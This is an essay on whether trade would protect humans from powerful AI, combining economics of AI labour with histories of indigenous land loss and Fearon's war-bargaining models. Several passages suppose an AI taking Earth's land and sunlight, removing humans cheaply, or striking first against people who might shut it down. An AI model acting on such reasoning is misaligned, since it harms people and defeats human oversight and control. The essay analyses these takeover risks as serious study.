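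The best AI now succeeds on roughly two in five projects in one test of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, while the three other models scored in the same table got between 17% and 22%.

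That is very fast progress for 13 months. But the index covers only projects that people can do remotely on a computer, so it is weak evidence about jobs like nursing or plumbing. Doing a project well in a test is also different from taking someone's job. In the Patel interview in June, Imas said any effect of AI was hard to see in American employment data, even among software engineers, except that hiring of junior developers was slightly below trend.

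### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

All these economists assume that the AI or its owners must either hire people or leave them alone. Yudkowsky drops this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who thought a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so big.

Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to you for that reason alone, and an AI likewise might not leave the gap just because the loss would be small.

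Yudkowsky gives the example of trying to sell Bernard Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Arnault would have reason to buy it only if it were worth that much to him and he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI would compare what humans could make for it with what it could make for itself from the same sunlight and land, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if what humans made were worth more.

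A rough calculation supports him. Earth's sunlight comes to about 21 million watts for each of its eight billion people. If the AI could turn a tenth of that into electricity, and each AI worker used 1,000 watts, ten times as much as a human body, it could run about 2,000 workers on one person's share. Trade alone would protect Earth's sunlight only if the average person were worth more to the AI than those 2,000 workers. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the average person would still have to be worth more than 20 of them.

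But an AI that wanted human workers wouldn't have to leave them all the planet's sunlight, most of which falls on sea, ice and desert. Crops turn roughly 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding a 100-watt human takes about 10,000 watts of light. On the same assumptions, that much light would run only one AI worker, and a person with a rare skill might conceivably be worth more than that worker. So trade could keep a few people alive on a well-run farm without saving the oceans, the forests or anyone who couldn't work.

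One reply to Yudkowsky is that rich people often buy things they don't need, so an AI even slightly fond of humans would leave them some sunlight. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted to. But then humans would survive because the AI liked them, as riding horses survive because people like them, and they wouldn't need to trade.

Another reply is that the AI might not want all that energy. If it had more than it could use, it would lose nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers that if an AI were content with one solar panel in the woods, companies would build another that worked harder, because it would make more money. That seems right while companies are still competing to build AI, but less certain once one AI is strong enough to stop the others.

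The $77 figure may also apply to the wrong stage of the AI's growth. Long before an AI had collectors all around the Sun, it would be building factories on Earth, and Earth's land and energy would be most of what it could use. Taking them from humans would then add far more than half a billionth to its income. But it might still need human workers at that stage.

The low value of Earth's light helps humans in one respect. If it is worth only $77 to an AI with $170 billion, then a fight that would cost the AI $100 isn't worth starting. People would only need to be able to do a little damage to deter it. But a superintelligence might be able to remove them for less than $77, which would put them in the position of Hume's creatures.

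### Work that people want from people

Some work might keep its value however good AI gets, because customers want a human to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector. It includes live performers, teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters. A doctor's job could belong to it even if AI made the diagnosis and filled in the insurance forms, as long as patients would pay more to hear the news from a person. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in the broad fields where this preference might matter.

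In an experiment Imas describes, people bid for art prints. They valued a print by a human 44% more if it was the only copy than if there were many. For a print by an AI the difference was only 21%, apparently because people assumed that anything made by AI could be reproduced. This shows that people care who made a picture, but not that they would pay a human accountant a living wage.

Restrepo doubts that only humans can provide the human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never gets tired and has the skill of a team of world experts, and asks whether you would really insist on seeing a human. In his model, AI can make up for a preference for humans by using more compute.

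Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human work could keep labour's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people who get up to 10 points of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 point from human work:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person, and L is the amount of human work, fixed at 1. The price of each thing depends on how much satisfaction a little more of it would bring. When K is 1, people spend 9% of their money on human work. When K reaches 5, they have nearly all the satisfaction that machines can give them, so machine-made goods are cheap and 52% of spending goes on human work. When K is 10, that share is 99%.

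Yet Trammell expects labour's share to approach zero eventually, because people will keep inventing new things to buy. In the Patel interview, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago who knew automation was coming. The economist might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. People are now vastly richer, but they spend almost nothing on singers because there are so many other things to buy.

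Watching a human perform also takes time that could be spent on something else, so if the alternatives become good enough, people may skip the performance even when it's free. Trammell notes that many people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a human driver at any price.

Imas replies that as countries get richer, people shift their spending towards other kinds of things rather than buying more of everything. Rich households today already spend relatively more on restaurants, education and entertainment. He accepts that labour's overall share may fall, but thinks it will remain substantial. Trammell answers in the comments that today's rich can choose only among things that already exist, so their habits are weak evidence about a world full of new inventions. Trammell's argument seems stronger, though both are guessing. Imas complains that nobody has collected data on which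 jobs customers want humans to do.

A tiny share of income needn't mean a low wage. Trammell points out that Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, but they earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, because they can trade with billions of foreigners who like Italian things.

### Customers without human tastes

An indifferent AI wouldn't be like those foreigners. Imas told Patel that he saw no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. His relational sector needs human customers who have money.

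Patel described an economy in which people would buy services from one another but would also want things that only machines made, and the machines wouldn't buy coffee from a human barista in return. Suppose each person in a town has $1,000 in savings and spends $100 a year, of which $60 goes to other people in the town and $40 to machines. The $60 stays in the town, so each person's savings fall by $40 a year and run out in 25 years unless something brings the money back. Dividends would do that if the townspeople owned the machines. Otherwise they would need to sell the AI something, or grow their own food on land that the AI might want.

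Working for the AI directly might be harder than Restrepo's formula suggests. In his model an extra person always adds something, so the wage stays above zero. Patel and Trammell discussed why a human might instead get in the way. People would be slow and might not understand how the machines communicate, and one unreliable step can spoil a whole product.

Suppose a product worth $1,000 takes 100 steps, and an AI gets each step right 99.99% of the time. About 99% of the products will work. If a person who is right 95% of the time takes over one step, only about 94% will work, which costs the AI about $49 per product. Even if the person works for free, the AI gains from using them only if doing that step itself would take more than $49 of compute.

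An AI might still want some things from humans specifically. Laws may require a human judge or a licensed human lawyer, though Trammell expects such rules to fade as AI-run institutions outcompete others. An AI might want to study humans, but it wouldn't need all eight billion of them. It might also have learned to like human art or company from the human writing it was trained on. People could then earn a living by providing these, but such an AI wouldn't be indifferent to people.

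Competition could work against such tastes. Patel argued that AI systems or firms that spend their income on growing will come to own more of the economy than those that spend it on human services. An AI might pay a human singer early on, for example, and then lose share of the economy to AIs that spend their money on more data centres instead.

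## Trade and treaties between Europeans and indigenous North Americans

People who can't sell their work to an AI might need land to support themselves, and the AI might want that land too. Indigenous North Americans faced a similar problem with Europeans. They could talk, make promises and own property, and they produced goods that Europeans badly wanted, but they lost most of the continent despite centuries of trade.

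### Beaver pelts at Hudson Bay

In the eighteenth century, the best European hats were made of felt from the soft underfur of beavers, which were becoming scarce in Europe. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670, bought pelts from the people around Hudson Bay, in what is now northern Canada. Its largest post, York Factory, served a region of nearly a million square kilometres. Perhaps 8,600 Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa people lived there, though this estimate is probably too low.

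The economic historians Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Agents of their Own Desires*, used the company's letters and accounts to show how hard these customers were to please. In 1739 a manager sent London a list of nineteen faulty goods. The kettles were too heavy for their size, the blankets were six to nine inches short, and the rings were too wide for most women's fingers. Iron caused the most trouble, because water froze in the smallest cracks and could make a hatchet break or a gun burst. The company paid its gunsmiths more and promised to throw out flawed hatchets. It never managed to sell its brass bracelets, because its customers made their own from old kettles.

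The company also paid to overcome the language barrier. It sent out boys from a London charity school, who could learn Cree while they were young. One of them, Henry Kelsey, wrote a Cree dictionary, and the company printed copies for its posts. Grace's explanation of why people don't trade with ants fits this case well, since the company could remove the language barrier and thought it worth the expense.

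The unit of account was the "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver skin. On the official price list a blanket cost 7 made beaver and a gallon of brandy cost 4, but managers usually charged more. In 1730 York Factory took in furs with a list value of 47,656 made beaver and handed over goods worth 33,734, including gifts, or about 71% of the furs' list value. The list was mainly a bookkeeping standard, so this gap doesn't prove that the company cheated the trappers.

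Changes in this percentage are more informative. According to Carlos and Lewis, a beaver pelt sold for about 5 shillings in London until 1722, and mostly for 7 to 9 shillings over the next two decades. At York Factory the trappers' share stayed around 70% until 1738, when a French trader set up a post in the region. By the early 1750s it had risen to 115%. London prices rose again in the 1740s, so competition can't explain the whole increase. But the earlier years suggest that the company kept the benefit of higher prices until its suppliers could sell to someone else.

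The company needed these suppliers alive and on their own land, because they did all the trapping and also brought fish and fowl to the posts. Neither side could coerce the other. War interrupted the supply of furs, so the company's traders tried to keep the peace among their suppliers, and even set up separate posts for old enemies.

For a time, people added value to a pelt by wearing it. After a year or more the stiff outer hairs fell out, which saved hatters the difficult job of removing them. From 1713 to 1726 worn pelts averaged 6.6 shillings, compared with 5.5 for fresh ones. Hatters then learned to treat fresh pelts with mercury salts, which poisoned the hatters, and from 1730 fresh pelts sold for more than worn ones in almost every year. Trappers could still sell fresh pelts, but they had lost one of their advantages.

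The trappers' best protection was that they could mostly live without the company. Hunting, gathering and other traditional work still took up at least 75 to 80% of their labour, though guns and kettles had probably become hard to give up.

Higher fur prices encouraged people to kill too many beavers. Fort Albany, another of the posts, received only 3,600 skins in 1770, down from an average of about 19,000 early in the century. In 1821 the company merged with its main rival, so trappers could no longer use competition between the two to get better terms. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* points out that the company also paid in credit, so people had to spend their earnings at the post where they sold their furs.

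People around Hudson Bay traded with the Hudson's Bay Company for about two hundred years without losing their land to it. In 1869 the company agreed to give up its claim to the region for £300,000 so that the land could become part of Canada, and nobody consulted the Cree. Over the following decades Canada wanted land for settlers and railways, so it made treaties with many of the northern peoples, who could sell their land only once.

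### Buying land or fighting for it

The early United States usually preferred to buy land from indigenous nations. By 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it, according to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021). The government had little money and no standing army, and indigenous nations fought well. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that using troops against trespassing settlers would be "more just and less expensive" than an Indian war.

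Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, turned this reasoning into an economic model. Each side compares what it would gain from fighting with what it would gain from negotiating, after subtracting the costs of each. As an invented example, suppose settlers want a valley that the tribe living there would sell for $5,000.

| | Settlers fight a strong tribe | Settlers fight a weaker tribe | The army fights a strong tribe |
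|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the valley | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost of taking it | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Part of that cost the settlers pay | $8,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Cheaper for the settlers | Buying | Fighting | Fighting |

The weaker tribe can still avoid a war, but only by selling for less than $4,000. In the last column, taxpayers elsewhere pay nine-tenths of the cost of the war, so the settlers prefer to fight even though the country spends $3,000 more than the valley would have cost. Unclear ownership can also lead to war. If several bands claim the valley and getting them all to agree would cost $4,000, buying it costs $9,000, which is more than the cost of fighting even a strong tribe.

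The broad pattern fits the model. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army, which the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers mostly had to fight for themselves or rely on local militias. Anderson and McChesney also argue, as quoted by Consortium News, that an army creates professional soldiers who benefit from war.

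The country as a whole also suffered few military casualties in its wars with Indians. By the end of the nineteenth century, the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes, with just over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing, according to Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict*. The two armies at Antietam, in the Civil War, had more than five times as many casualties in one day.

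*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) finds support for the model among settlers who couldn't pass the cost of war on to anyone else. The Acadians, French settlers with almost no government and no army to call on, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy in eastern Canada for more than a century. But they mostly farmed salt marsh they had drained, so they may also have taken less of the land the Mi'kmaq needed. The arrangement ended in 1755, when British forces began deporting the Acadians.

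A newer study fits the army explanation less well. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected records of violence involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. Small groups of settlers in counties with virtually no government drove most of the conflicts, and the killing stopped when state institutions arrived. Fewer people died where tribes were well organised and militarily strong.

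The two findings can be reconciled. Miners attacking a small, scattered people needed no subsidy from taxpayers, because the attack cost them little. An army makes a difference where the people on the land can fight back. The basic idea of the model survives, but the dates of battles and treaties are weak evidence that the army caused the change, because other things changed in the same decades. For example, *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier) finds that between 1869 and 1890 immigration, combined with access to railways, raised the probability of conflict by about 46%.

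Counting treaties as trade is also generous. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) adds an earlier stage to the model, in which settlers can threaten a tribe, scare off its game or spread disease before they make an offer. Coercion takes effort, but it lowers the price of the land, so settlers use some even when they intend to buy. In this model, trade can make open war less likely because a tribe that depends on settlers' goods will accept a smaller payment for its land.

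The Cree had shopped around for better prices when the French arrived, but indigenous nations selling land couldn't do so after a 1790 law made the US federal government the only valid buyer. They typically received two cents an acre or less, and in the early nineteenth century the government resold the land for at least two dollars an acre.

Neither trade nor law protected the Cherokee of Georgia from losing their land. They farmed, produced a surplus and took their case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. A small group of Cherokee without authority then signed a treaty giving up the land, and the army marched the rest to what is now Oklahoma, with thousands of deaths.

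In 1851 and 1852, federal commissioners in California signed eighteen treaties with more than a hundred nations, which agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret until 1905. One of California's senators said that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army couldn't keep miners off it.

Indigenous communities in Michigan did better. The government pressed them to move west too, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues suggest this was probably because settlers had less interest in Michigan's cold climate and poor soil.

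Travellers who only wanted to cross the land had less reason to fight indigenous people than the settlers who came later and wanted to keep it. Christianity Today's *Don't Circle the Wagons* (2007) describes a historian's evidence that wagon trains bound for California and Oregon had much to gain from trading with the people along the route, and that both sides knew it.

### The Black Hills

The Lakota, or western Sioux, got unusually good terms because they had won a war. In 1866 the United States began building forts along a road through their hunting grounds to the goldfields of Montana. The Lakota and their allies attacked the forts for two years, until the government decided to abandon them. The historian Richard White (1978) describes the Lakota as an expanding power, and other nations on the plains often feared them more than they feared white Americans.

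In the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), the US government promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use" of a reservation that included the western half of today's South Dakota, including the Black Hills. No later sale of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. The government also promised four years of food rations to families that settled there.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, and miners poured in. The next year the government offered $6 million for the hills, and the Sioux refused. President Grant then privately decided to stop using the army to keep miners out. In 1876 he went to war with the Lakota who had stayed off the reservation. They and their Cheyenne allies killed Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn that June, but they lost the war.

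By then, many Sioux relied on government food because the bison herds were shrinking. In August 1876 Congress voted to end the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. The treaty required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men, but commissioners collected only about a tenth. Congress took the land anyway in February 1877.

Economists call this a commitment problem. A deal can suit both sides when they make it, but one side may later have both the power and an incentive to break it. In 1868 the United States wanted peace more than it wanted the Black Hills. The discovery of gold then made the hills more valuable, and the Sioux were easier to coerce because they were hungry. The treaty protected the Sioux only while the government had other reasons to keep it.

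The Sioux spent most of the next century seeking compensation in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed it to them. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the estimated value of the hills in 1877, plus simple interest at 5% a year, for a total of about $105 million. The government's offer in 1875 had been about a third of the land's estimated value. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the award to roughly $2.6 billion.

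The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back and think taking payment would end their claim. The fund has since grown to well over a billion dollars. The ruling shows that a government can hold itself to account, but it took 103 years, and the court awarded money instead of the land.

### Nutmeg growers on the Banda Islands

The United States wanted indigenous people's land and had little use for the people themselves. The Dutch East India Company, by contrast, wanted a product that the people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, grew and were willing to sell. This was nutmeg, which in the early seventeenth century grew only on those islands, but producing it was not enough to keep the islanders safe.

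Some of the islanders' leaders had signed contracts promising to sell only to the Dutch. Other islanders kept selling to Asian and English traders, who brought food and often offered better terms. The Cree had raised their prices by dealing with two rival buyers. When the islanders did much the same, the company decided to get rid of them.

In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, invaded the Banda Islands with a large force. Perhaps 15,000 people had lived there. The company's soldiers killed or enslaved many of them, others starved or fled, and roughly a thousand were left. The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots for Dutch planters and brought in enslaved workers from elsewhere. It kept some of the islanders to teach the newcomers how to tend the trees.

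The company could do this partly because of how nutmeg grows. The trees stood in groves on a few small islands, where overseers could watch the workers and ships could keep other buyers away. Nobody could have supervised trappers across a million square kilometres of forest in winter. Although nutmeg itself was irreplaceable, the company could replace most of the people who grew it, because a few experienced growers could teach new workers to tend the trees.

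### Disease, settlement and policy

Disease probably killed more indigenous North Americans than violence did, but nobody can say exactly what share of the deaths it caused, because the size of the original population is so uncertain. Carlos and colleagues report estimates of 1.2 million to 18 million people north of urban Mexico before Europeans came, though more recent archaeological work has lowered the top of the range to about 6 million. By 1900 the US census counted fewer than 250,000 indigenous people. Carlos and colleagues also cite recent research suggesting that earlier scholars overestimated the effect of European diseases.

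Around Hudson Bay, where there were traders but few settlers, smallpox killed a large part of the indigenous population in 1781 and 1782. The survivors went on trapping and trading, and kept most of their land for nearly another century. This suggests that disease could devastate a people without dispossessing them, although it left them with fewer fighters when settlers did come.

Where settlers arrived in large numbers, the causes of population decline are harder to separate. Settlers brought infections and drove off game, and hungry people are more likely to die when they fall ill. In California, the indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in the early 1870s. The historian Benjamin Madley counted roughly 9,500 to 16,000 killings in those years, which would account for 8 to 13% of the fall. Most of the rest came from disease, hunger and low birth rates, but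 settlers and officials made all of these worse by forcing people off their land and into unpaid work.

Responsibility for the loss of land is clearer than responsibility for the deaths from smallpox. The Senate chose to hide the California treaties, and Congress chose to stop feeding the Sioux. Settlers created the pressure for land, often by moving in illegally, and the government chose to reward them. From 1830 Congress repeatedly let squatters buy the land they had occupied at the minimum price, which encouraged more people to squat. In 1871 it ended treaty-making with indigenous nations.

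### What AI writers make of this history

Yudkowsky uses this history in his essay on why a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight. He writes that Ricardo's theorem doesn't show that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because their labour might be worth less than the land. Another writer replied that this is slightly wrong, because the theorem does imply that Europeans would be better off trading than staying at home.

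That correction is fair, and the Hudson's Bay Company shows that the gains from trade were real. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because Europeans could gain more by taking the land than by trading, just as Freedonia could gain more by robbery.

Another critic of the trade argument wrote that "we" didn't trade much with Native Americans. A reader called this wildly mistaken and pointed to the fur and deerskin trade, large land purchases, and wampum (shell beads that were sometimes legal money in Massachusetts). The critic replied that the trade was still very small compared with the theft.

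The reader was right that trade was extensive. The critic may also be right about the proportions, since the land was probably worth far more than all the furs. But the reader's correction makes the precedent worse for anyone hoping that trade will protect humans from AI. Europeans made a lot of money from trade and often took the land anyway. If they had never tried trading, one could hope that an AI would notice an opportunity they had missed.

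The reader claimed only that a large gap in power doesn't by itself stop two sides from trading. The Cree example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the company couldn't coerce the Cree in the years when they traded so successfully. By 1877 the United States could coerce the Sioux, and it broke a nine-year-old treaty with them.

Similarly, an AI that had once needed human workers might later want their land instead. People might then be safest in places it had no use for, as the communities that stayed in Michigan were.

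## Māori and the British Crown: the power to resist as a bargaining asset

The Lakota got good terms from the United States after beating its army, and lost the Black Hills once they could no longer defeat it. Much the same happened to Māori in New Zealand between 1840 and the 1880s, where population figures show the shift in strength more clearly.

About 80,000 Māori lived in New Zealand in 1840, according to Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia. *Taupori Māori*, by Pool and Kukutai, puts the ratio of Pākehā (people of European descent) to Māori at about one to 40, which implies roughly 2,000 Pākehā. These are estimates, and NZHistory's *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901* describes the size of the Māori population as unclear for the first two-thirds of the 19th century.

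Māori also had guns. By 1840 they were selling crops and land for firearms, according to Facts and Details, and tribes had been using muskets against one another for about thirty years. They had quickly taken up pigs and potatoes, and they fed the settlers' towns and, in the early 1850s, shipped food to Australia. They were hardly the weaker side at that point, because they could talk with the British, owned the country, produced more than they ate, and could inflict heavy losses on anyone who tried to seize their land.

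### A treaty in two languages

Britain wanted to govern its unruly settlers in New Zealand and keep other powers out, and conquest would have been expensive. Its representative, William Hobson, arrived in 1840 with a handful of officials and offered Māori chiefs a treaty. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi that year, nearly all on copies in Māori.

In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs gave Queen Victoria sovereignty. In the Māori text they gave her *kawanatanga*, roughly the right to govern, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority over their lands, villages and treasures. A chief could reasonably think he had agreed to a governor who would keep the settlers in order. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded that the chiefs who signed in the north in February 1840 had not given up their sovereignty.

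So two peoples who could talk to each other, with a missionary to translate, still ended up with different agreements. For some years this mattered little, because the governor didn't have enough soldiers to impose the English version outside the towns. In 1845 Hōne Heke, one of the first chiefs to sign the treaty, went to war with the British in the north. British troops stormed a fortified village at Ōhaeawai, and about a hundred of them were killed or wounded within minutes. The next year a new governor, George Grey, pardoned Heke and his allies and took none of their land.

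### What resistance is worth

A model in the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain this leniency. It starts from the puzzle of why wars happen. Fighting damages both sides, so if they expect the same outcome, they should be able to agree on a division in advance and avoid the damage.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than war. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

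The two sides don't have to be equally strong. Suppose the stronger side would win a war with probability p, and its losses from fighting would be c, measured as a share of the prize. War is worth p − c to the stronger side, so it won't accept a peace that gives it less. The weaker side can keep at most the rest, which is 1 − p + c.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the stronger side | Most the weaker side can keep |
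|---|---|---|
| 60% | $10 | $50 |
| 99% | $10 | $11 |
| 99% | $1 | $2 |
| 99% | $50 | $51 |

When the stronger side's chance of winning rises from 60% to 99%, the weaker side's best possible deal drops from $50 to $11. In practice the cost of fighting usually drops too, as in the third row, because a side that is almost sure to win tends to win quickly.

The last row shows how a people with no chance of winning a war might still do well. Fearon measures the cost of fighting relative to the value of what the winner gets, so a war that costs a million pounds could be worth fighting for a fertile plain but not for a swamp. Even in 1921, Māori outnumbered Pākehā in the Hokianga district of the far north. Pool and Kukutai explain that poor soil or bad roads had held back Pākehā settlement in such areas.

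These figures are upper limits. If the stronger side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it only has to give the weaker side as much as that side would expect to get by fighting. That is $30 in the first row, if the weaker side would also lose $10 by fighting, and nothing in the other three rows.

### The settlers catch up

The Māori population fell to about 56,000 by 1858, mostly because of introduced diseases. Pool and Kukutai estimate that warfare between tribes directly or indirectly caused perhaps 700 of some 4,000 Māori deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, but NZHistory calls those wars a major factor in the decline. Immigrants kept arriving, and around 1858 the number of settlers reached the number of Māori.

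By 1860, 65% of the land had passed out of Māori ownership. The Crown had bought most of it, often for very little, because the English text of the treaty gave it the first right to buy and it mostly kept other buyers out. The largest purchases were in the South Island, where few Māori lived.

Each sale also made the next one harder to refuse, because it brought in more settlers. When land is a source of strength, giving some up weakens the seller in every later negotiation, a problem Fearon illustrates with Finland. In 1939 Stalin asked the Finns for tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. They refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would rather have avoided.

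Several tribes in the central North Island evidently saw the danger. In 1858 they chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, in large part to unite against further sales. Two years later, war broke out at Waitara in Taranaki after the governor bought a block of land from one chief over the objections of a more senior one. The fighting ended in a truce.

In July 1863 Grey, now governor again, sent troops into the Waikato, the heartland of the king's supporters. At the peak of the fighting, the Crown had as many as 18,000 men, counting colonial forces, against perhaps 4,000 Māori. Most of the Māori fighters also had to go home to plant and harvest, while the British regulars were full-time soldiers.

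Waikato Māori had been supplying Auckland with food, but the trade didn't save them, because their land was worth more to the settlers than their wheat. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein mentions research suggesting that a rising power has less reason to demand new terms from a country it trades with profitably. British taxpayers were also paying for much of the army. Fearon's model leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others pay for it, but such leaders probably mattered a good deal in New Zealand, as they did on the American frontier.

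In December 1863 the colony's parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act, which let the government confiscate land in districts where it judged tribes to be in rebellion. The government took more than three million acres across the North Island. It later paid for some of this land and returned some, often to different owners. Officials hoped that selling the land to settlers would help pay for the war.

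The confiscations depended more on the quality of the soil than on the conduct of the owners. Ngāti Maniapoto, one of the tribes most committed to the war, lost very little land because their hilly country was beyond the army's reach. Some people who had stayed out of the fighting lost good farmland.

### The King Country

After the defeat, King Tāwhiao, Pōtatau's son, withdrew with his followers into Maniapoto territory south of the Pūniu River. They closed the border, and Europeans who crossed it without permission risked their lives. The government left this region, the King Country, largely alone until the 1880s.

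By then the colony could probably have conquered it. But the last British regiments left New Zealand in 1870, so the colonists would have had to fight and pay for the war themselves. The territory was also less valuable than the Waikato. In the table's terms, the Crown had a high chance of winning but also a high c.

The colony wanted a railway from Auckland to Wellington, and the best route ran through the King Country. Tāwhiao made peace in 1881, and between 1883 and 1885 the Maniapoto leaders negotiated with the government and let the railway in. In return, they wanted to control what happened to their land. The Waitangi Tribunal has since found that the Crown broke important promises it made in these talks. Once the railway had brought settlers and officials into the district, the Crown no longer had to keep those promises to gain access.

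Losing land also led to more Māori deaths. Pool and Kukutai report that in any region where Māori lost their land, child mortality rose markedly and took decades to come back down. The Māori population reached its lowest point, about 42,000, in 1896.

Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, at first only to hear complaints about new breaches of the treaty. In 1985 it let the Tribunal investigate claims going back to 1840. In 1995 the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes for the invasion and agreed to return land and pay money, together worth $170 million. That was a small fraction of what the confiscated land was worth by then.

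Fearon's model can't explain these settlements, since nobody in 1995 thought the Waikato tribes might go to war. But Māori could vote, sue and march on parliament, and politicians needed support from voters who cared about the treaty. The treaty regained some force because both peoples now lived under a government that either could help vote out.

### When the other side is getting stronger

The Crown could not have made a believable promise in 1840 about how it would behave in 1863. The Sioux faced the same commitment problem, and Fearon shows how it can cause a war that neither side wants.

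Suppose two sides are dividing something that yields $100 a year, and the winner of a war would keep it for good. Both sides value a dollar next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9), so an endless income of $100 a year, starting now, is worth $1,000. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but everyone knows that its chance will be 99% from next year on. Fighting costs each side $10.

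If the weaker side fights now, it can expect 40% of $1,000, minus $10, or $390. If it waits, the stronger side can give it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year the weaker side could expect nothing from a fight (1% of $1,000, minus $10), so the stronger side could then take everything. The weaker side would rather have $390 than $100, so it attacks, and it would do so even if the war cost it $250.

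Yet a better deal exists for both sides. A guarantee of $40 a year would be worth $400 to the weaker side and would leave the stronger side with $600, instead of the $590 it expects from war. The deal fails because both sides know that the stronger one will be able to stop paying next year.

Fearon's general condition for such an attack is

δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)^2

where δ is the discount factor, p1 and p2 are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is what the war would cost the declining side, counted in years of the whole prize. In the example, the left side is 0.291 and the right side is 0.001. The declining side needn't expect anyone to attack it later. As Fearon puts it, what it fears is the peace it will have to accept.

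By this logic, Māori should have attacked in the 1840s, when they greatly outnumbered the settlers. Heke did fight, but most tribes stayed out and some helped the British. One explanation is that the model assumes a single decision-maker with foresight. Māori were many tribes with old quarrels, and several profited from trade with the settlers. Chiefs also had little reason in 1840 to expect that the Pākehā population would grow from 2,000 to nearly 60,000 within twenty years.

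The British attacked in 1863 even though they were the rising power and could have grown stronger by waiting. Grey said he was forestalling an attack on Auckland, though historians have doubted this. A rising power can have a real motive to strike first, since it may expect its rival to attack before the balance shifts further. Goldstein argues that people might likewise want to shut an AI down before it got stronger, and that the AI, knowing this, might move first.

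The temptation is worse if striking first is an advantage. Suppose that in a dispute over $100, one side would win 75% of the time if it attacked first and only 45% if it waited for the other to attack. Fighting costs each side $10. A surprise attack is then worth $65 to the first side, so it wants at least that much to keep the peace. The other side would win 55% of the time if it attacked first, so it wants at least $45. Together they want at least $110, so no division of the $100 is safe, even though both sides would prefer some divisions to a war in which neither had surprise. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large often causes wars by itself, but a smaller one still narrows the range of deals that can hold.

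Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars, surprise attacks and quarrels over strategic territory share a basic mechanism. Each involves a bargain that one side will later be able to undo.

A slow shift in power is less likely to start a war because, as Goldstein notes, the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain peacefully. But the declining side can still lose a great deal. Māori lost most of their land before 1860 by selling it, with fairly little fighting.

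### Emus and elephants

Animals can be expensive to fight too. In 1932 about 20,000 emus were eating and trampling wheat around Campion in Western Australia, and the army sent a few soldiers with two machine guns. The birds scattered whenever the shooting started, and the army gave up. The officer in charge claimed 986 kills from just under 10,000 rounds, or about ten rounds a bird.

The emus had won, in a way, but they got no settlement. Farmers would gladly have left them some grain and water if the birds had agreed to stay off the wheat. Since nobody could make that offer to an emu, the government instead paid bounties to people who shot them, and these hunters killed far more birds than the army had.

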